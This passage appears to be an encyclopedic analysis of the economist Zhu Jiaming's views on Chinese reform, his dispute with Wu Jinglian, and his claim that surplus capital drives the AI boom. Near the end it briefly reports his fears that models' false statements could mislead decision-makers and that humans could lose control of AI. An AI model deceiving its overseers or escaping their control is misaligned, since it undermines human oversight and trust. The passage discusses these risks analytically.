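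Another difficulty is that property explains low inflation much better after 1998, when the state stopped allotting cheap rental housing through employers, than before. In 1994, when many city households still rented this way, consumer prices rose by about 24 per cent. Idle factory capacity probably also helped keep inflation low, because a factory with spare machines can meet extra demand without raising its prices, though Zhu does not make this argument. He nevertheless kept the idea of a sector that absorbs surplus money, and in his 2026 Hefei speech he gave that role to technology.

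### The disagreement with Wu Jinglian

Wu Jinglian is the only living Chinese economist whom Zhu singles out for blame in the essay. Zhu calls him the representative of a "Chinese-style neoliberalism" that had unprecedented influence from the 1990s until about 2010. In Zhu's view, the economists of this school were limited by their training and their knowledge of China and the modern world. He argues that they treated the market as an absolute ideal and so misled reform, in the same years that "crony capitalism", the enrichment of people with connections to power, "grew wild".

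Wu, born in 1930, believed in central planning until the Cultural Revolution. He became the leading advocate of "coordinated reform", which means changing enterprises, markets, taxes and banks together because each depends on the others. His colleagues included Zhou Xiaochuan and Lou Jiwei, who had argued at Moganshan for adjusting prices in small steps. Caixin's *Wu Jinglian and His Disciples Were The Key Brains Behind Reform* (2018) quotes the economist Xu Chenggang, who considers Wu's influence on reform the greatest and longest-lasting of any economist's. In April 1992 Wu proposed that the Party make a socialist market economy its goal, and six months later it did. Zhu's claim that reform had outgrown this goal was also a criticism of Wu's best-known success.

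In an August 2014 interview, republished as Wang Shuo's *Economist Wu Jinglian Explains Why Reform Has Been So Vital* (2024), Wu had argued that most of China's problems came from reform that was too slow and incomplete. He said corruption arises when officials decide who gets scarce resources, so giving them more control makes it worse. His example was the gap between planned and market prices in the 1980s.

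His example from later years was state enterprises. The government had brought private investors into many subsidiaries, but it still wholly owned the parent companies, which managed the subsidiaries as before. The parents benefited from the private money and had little reason to change. According to Wu, this is why reform of state firms slowed after 2003 and 2004.

Zhu and Wu both saw officials profiting from their power over markets, and both thought state companies had too strong a position. They differ over whether a fuller market would have solved these problems. The price gap is good evidence for Wu, because resellers could no longer profit from it once the two tracks merged. The remaining opportunities for corruption were largest where the state still controlled supply, as with land and bank credit. Zhu's own work supports this, since in 2012 he had blamed the alliance of government,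 banks and state firms for distorting credit. He also offers little evidence that Wu's ideas caused crony capitalism, beyond the fact that both flourished in the same years.

"Neoliberalism" does not describe Wu's programme well either, because the programme did not rely on markets alone. The project he led from 1992 to 1994 recommended a stronger central bank, a payroll tax and a social security system, according to Caixin, and he later called for a market economy under the rule of law.

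Zhu's case is stronger on the harm to workers. Wu did more than anyone to bring to China the ideas of János Kornai, the Hungarian economist who showed that state firms waste money when they know the government will rescue them. Those ideas strengthened the argument for the overhaul of the 1990s, which brought closures and mass layoffs. Because that reform was carried out, Wu's explanation that reform was incomplete explains the harm to the laid-off workers only if the missing part was the social protection his group had also proposed.

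They also disagreed about how far reform could be planned. In 2013 the Party adopted a programme of sixty reform tasks. Wu, who believed that partial changes often fail, praised it highly and hoped to see it carried out in full. Zhu doubted that anyone could design reform on that scale. He also thought that when the economy went wrong, it was very hard to tell whether the cause was an underdeveloped market or bad government intervention. If he was right about that, the record of the past forty years cannot fully settle his argument with Wu.

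## The Hengqin institute and Zhu's argument about capital and AI

Since at least May 2023, Zhu has chaired the academic and technical committee of the Shulian digital finance institute (数链数字金融研究院) at Hengqin, in southern Guangdong. Hengqin belongs to the city of Zhuhai, but only a river, less than 200 metres wide at its narrowest, separates it from Macao. In September 2021 China published a plan for Guangdong and Macao to develop Hengqin together. According to Wang Xinlei (2021), in *从横琴方案看粤澳产业合作新机遇* ("New opportunities for Guangdong-Macao industry in the Hengqin plan"), the plan's main purpose is to diversify Macao's economy, and modern finance is one of the industries it promotes.

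The institute's English name is the Hengqin Digital Alliance Institute for Digital Finance Research. Xinhua Silk Road reported in *The 3rd Shizimen Finance Week pools ideas to deepen Hengqin-Macao financial cooperation* (2020) that an earlier "Digital Alliance Initiative" came out of a finance conference in Zhuhai in November 2020. The initiative proposed building economic networks on blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central bookkeeper. The Chinese Institute of Digital Assets helped publish a paper on digital currency at the same conference. That institute is probably the Digital Assets Institute (数字资产研究院), where Zhu held a similar post in June 2023. The Hengqin institute may well have grown out of this circle, but the press reports and author's notes that give Zhu's title do not name its founders.

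His title suggests that he guides the institute's research, though in public he has mostly given speeches. At a conference in Guangzhou on 25 May 2023, he said the institute was studying financial technology but had no mature result yet, according to Nina and Jasmine in *Influence of AI technology on finance industry to be examined*. He said the institute was also looking for a way to combine 3D printing with "digital humans", computer-generated figures that AI animates. The speech shows that Zhu had resumed public work in mainland China at least three and a half years before he spoke in Hefei.

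### From digital money to ChatGPT

Zhu began studying blockchain and the digital economy systematically around 2010, according to Zhang Rui's (2026) interview for 每经网, *做投资的都该醒醒了！对话知名经济学家朱嘉明* ("Time for investors to wake up"). That would be very early, since Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, started in 2009. The date is plausible because Zhu was then writing a history of Chinese money, but it comes from an admiring introduction that also praises his forecasts.

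By 2023 he was treating digital money and AI as connected. In June, Zhu (2023) surveyed the technology behind ChatGPT in *人工智能大模型* ("Large AI models"), published in *Twenty-First Century*, the Hong Kong journal that had printed his 2018 essay. His example of the connection was Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project of OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman that promised a private digital identity and a new financial system. More than 1.5 million people had joined the trial of its digital wallet by May 2023.

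The article is more useful as a record of Zhu's expectations at the time than as a guide to the technology. He repeated an estimate that AI would use 15 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. Data centres of every kind used about 485 terawatt-hours that year, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), which is less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. He also expected larger models to run into physical limits and diminishing returns, and thought a truly general model was still a long way off.

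Six months later, in December 2023, Zhu published *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記* ("Notes on forty-five years of China's economic reform"). He argued that China should accept that its economic reform was over, and perhaps had been since the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In his view, that reform belonged to China's industrialization, and every period needs its own kind of reform. China now needed only ordinary government, with structural changes where necessary. He named organizations that run on blockchain rules without a central manager as one new direction, and ended by asking whether AI would drive the next reform, this time worldwide.

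### The claim that AGI arrived in 2026

By the time of the Hefei speech, which 每经网 reported on 4 December 2026, Zhu no longer thought general AI was far off. He said AI had entered the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, that year, because the leading models had passed three thresholds together:

- **Generality.** Models improve faster than the tests designed to measure them, and they score above the human baseline on many of these tests.
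- **Autonomy.** In little more than a year, the length of task that a leading model can finish alone grew from several hours to about 40.
- **Creativity.** AI has begun to solve problems that no one had solved. Zhu cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude completed in November 2026. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and a computer has checked it.

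The third is the hardest to dispute, since the conjecture had been open since 1859. Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Zhu's thresholds, as reported, have no cut-offs, and someone who reserves the term for a system that can do any job a person can might accept all his evidence and still reject the label. His economic argument requires only that AI be useful enough to attract very large investments, whether or not it counts as AGI.

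### From surplus money to discovery

Zhu's main claim in Hefei was that surplus capital is the fundamental driving force of the intelligent economy, in which AI and computing power are basic inputs. The term "intelligent economy" is not his alone. The Chinese government's 2026 work report called for building one, and in *智能经济新形态“新”向何方* (2026) ("What is new about the intelligent economy"), the economist Yin Zhichao explained the idea as a change in how production, consumption and government work. Zhu adds an account of where the money comes from, in five steps:

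1. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks kept interest rates low and bought bonds with newly created money, which left the world with too much money.
2. Surplus money became surplus capital, meaning that more money was looking for projects than projects were looking for money.
3. Technology companies soaked it up like a sponge.
4. New firms spent it, and many failed. Bubbles helped to restore balance by using up the surplus.
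5. What remained became computing power, which produced scientific discoveries.

He supported the first steps with American figures for 2007 to 2025. The last column works out the yearly growth they imply.

| | 2025 level as a multiple of 2007 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq share index | 8.76 | 12.8% |
| Federal Reserve assets | 7.4 | 11.8% |
| M2 | 2.98 | 6.3% |
| Prices | 1.54 | 2.4% |

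M2 grew much faster than prices, which fits the idea that some of the money was not spent in shops. But the Nasdaq grew about 2.9 times as much as M2 (8.76 divided by 2.98), so money growth alone does not explain its rise. The rest must come from higher profits at technology companies or from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Zhu could attribute the higher valuations to surplus money, but not the profits that Microsoft or Nvidia earn by selling products people want.

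The Federal Reserve's assets seem to match the Nasdaq better, but this depends on the years chosen. They peaked in 2022 at about ten times their 2007 level and had fallen by roughly a quarter by the end of 2025. The Nasdaq more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

Another of his figures weakens the argument. American investment in information technology reached 4.55 per cent of GDP in 2025, just above the 4.40 per cent of the internet boom in 2000. But in 2000 the Fed's interest rate was about 6 per cent, and central banks had not yet begun buying bonds on this scale. A promising technology was evidently enough to attract nearly as much investment, relative to GDP, without the surplus that Zhu considers essential.

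His claim about where investors' money went is better supported. AI's share of global venture capital, which funds young companies, rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, and venture investment over the whole period came to about $1.7 trillion. By his own figures, however, AI makes up only about 2 per cent of the world's fixed investment, so his statement that most new capital went to AI is true of venture capital but not of investment in general. The statement could be closer to true if "new" means the increase from one year to the next. For example, if world investment grew from 100 to 103 while AI's share doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, AI would account for about a third of the increase, though still not most of it.

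Technology, the sponge in this argument, absorbs money as property did in his 2018 essay, and in the September interview he even called it the biggest "black hole" for investment. Technology is less suited to absorbing money than land is, because a seller of land may bank the proceeds, while a company that builds a data centre spends the money on chips, electricity and wages, which immediately adds to demand for goods. Technology also did not absorb all the money created during the pandemic, since American inflation passed 9 per cent in 2022.

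### The timing of the boom

If surplus money determines how fast AI grows, AI should have boomed in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero and central banks were buying bonds fastest, and then slowed when borrowing became expensive. The Fed began raising its rate in March 2022 and took it above 5 per cent in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during these increases, in November 2022, and the rise in AI's share of venture capital that Zhu describes came afterwards. Cryptocurrencies and unprofitable start-ups fit his theory much better, as they soared in 2021 and fell in 2022.

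The best reply is that the rate rises slowed the creation of money without removing most of what already existed. M2 shrank slightly but stayed far above its 2007 level. The largest technology companies had built up cash and profits while rates were low, so they could pay for data centres without borrowing much at higher rates. Cheap money had also funded the earlier research, including GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2020, before rates rose. Higher rates then made other projects less attractive, and investors with money left over put it into the one field that seemed likely to grow exceptionally fast.

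This reply convincingly explains why so much money was available when ChatGPT appeared. But it makes surplus capital a condition for the boom, while the technology determined when the boom began and which industry it favoured. Zhu said something similar in September, when he told Zhang that AI is a technology-driven industry in which supply creates its own demand. That is hard to reconcile with his calling capital the fundamental force three months later. Capital and technology may reinforce each other, with results attracting money that buys the computing power for further results, and this would be a more defensible version of his claim.

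The first step of the chain is also open to doubt. Ben Bernanke, who later led the Federal Reserve, argued in 2005 that households and governments in many countries were saving more than firms wanted to invest, which pushed interest rates down. On that view, capital was in surplus before central banks started buying bonds, and that surplus was partly why interest rates were low. China in 2026 offers some support for this. According to figures Zhang cited to Zhu, output of AI-related electronic components and equipment was up 24.7 per cent in July, while retail sales rose only 0.6 per cent. Zhu blamed weak consumption on slow growth in jobs and incomes, which has little to do with the Fed.

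### Share bubbles and debt bubbles

Zhu advised investors in Hefei to treat failure as a normal part of the system, because a few successes pay for many losses. He also told them to remember that holding cash costs more as the money supply grows, and to distinguish share bubbles from debt bubbles. 每经网's report does not explain that distinction, but economists commonly draw it, and it affects how reassuring his argument is.

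Suppose that a data centre costs 100 million yuan and that newer chips then reduce its value to 60 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they bear the whole 40 million loss. If they paid 20 million and borrowed 80 million from one lender, they lose their 20 million and the lender loses another 20 million. If the lender had only 15 million of its own capital, it would fail, and its other customers would lose their source of credit even if they had nothing to do with AI. Zhu's idea that bubbles usefully consume surplus capital is reasonable in the first case, but in the second a bubble can also destroy healthy businesses.

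The Bank of England's warning of November 2026 doesn't contradict Zhu's distinction, but it suggests that AI is moving towards the second case. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that then buys its chips. The chip maker is buying shares, but it may borrow on the basis of those sales, so a fall in the AI company's value can cause a debt problem. The Bank also thought that share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

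In China much of the risk lies with local governments. Sheng Songcheng (2026) warns in *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* ("Local governments should avoid investing heavily in AI while neglecting consumption") that many of them see AI computing centres as a replacement for property and pay for them with subsidies, special bonds and advances from their investment companies. China had nearly 150 such centres in November 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction. By one estimate Sheng cites, average use of their computing power was about 30 per cent. One centre in a western city used less than 30 per cent of its capacity and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

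These figures are a problem for the last step of Zhu's argument, that computing power leads to discovery, because a computing centre without customers produces no discoveries. They are also a problem for his statement in Hefei that demand for computing power has no obvious upper limit. Sheng thinks that useful capacity is scarce in China while inefficient capacity stands idle. Surplus capital can evidently pay for the wrong kind, and because chips lose their value within a few years, a local government cannot wait for demand to catch up the way a landowner can.

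Zhu is less worried about a crash than the Bank or Sheng, partly because he believes the old business cycles disappeared after 2008. In September he named three of them: the Kitchin cycle of three or four years in firms' inventories, the Juglar cycle of about a decade in equipment, and the Kuznets cycle of around twenty years in building. He thinks a cycle of technological innovation now dominates. Yet China's property market boomed for two decades and has slumped since 2021, which looks very much like a Kuznets cycle. Technology has also had busts, such as the one after 2000, when the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value.

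### A race that is hard to slow

In Hefei, Zhu spoke only briefly about the dangers of AI. He said laboratories around the world were competing for the lead, and that geopolitics made the race hard to slow even for those who recognized the risks. He has made few fuller statements on the subject, and the main one is a section of the June 2023 article.

There he wrote that people might lose more than their jobs and become tools of the models. He also feared that some people would use AI against others, that models' false statements would mislead decision-makers, and that humans might lose control of AI. He cited the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a pause in AI development. He reported the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, that stopping development might be rational but would not happen. Zhu compared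 AI to Pandora's box and doubted that anyone could close it. He suggested that settling Mars might at least preserve a seed of humanity.

Zhu compared Hinton's regrets with those of Einstein and Oppenheimer over nuclear weapons. The comparison only partly supports his pessimism. Rivalry drove the nuclear arms race, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their missiles, because each could count the other's and neither wanted to pay for an endless build-up. Software would be harder for states to inspect, though large data centres and advanced chip factories are easier to find. Zhu does not discuss whether such an agreement could work for AI, or mention an obstacle that his own economic argument implies. If investors have more money than projects, they will press for AI to grow even where governments would accept a slower pace.

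His policy proposals mostly favour developing AI faster. In September he called for a systematic industrial policy for AI, with more money and people for basic research and advanced manufacturing, where he thought China was still weak. This is a consistent position for a country that expects its rivals to keep racing, but it also gives them a reason to do the same.

Zhu expects AI to replace many jobs and then, after a difficult transition, to create others that nobody can yet predict. He told Zhang that AI agents would be the main contributors to productivity within three to five years. Agents don't need consumer goods, but people do, so people must have an income from somewhere, and firms that sell what AI produces depend on that income too. Zhu wants the state to raise welfare, narrow the gap between rich and poor and guarantee a basic minimum to almost everyone, whether or not they have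 an employer.
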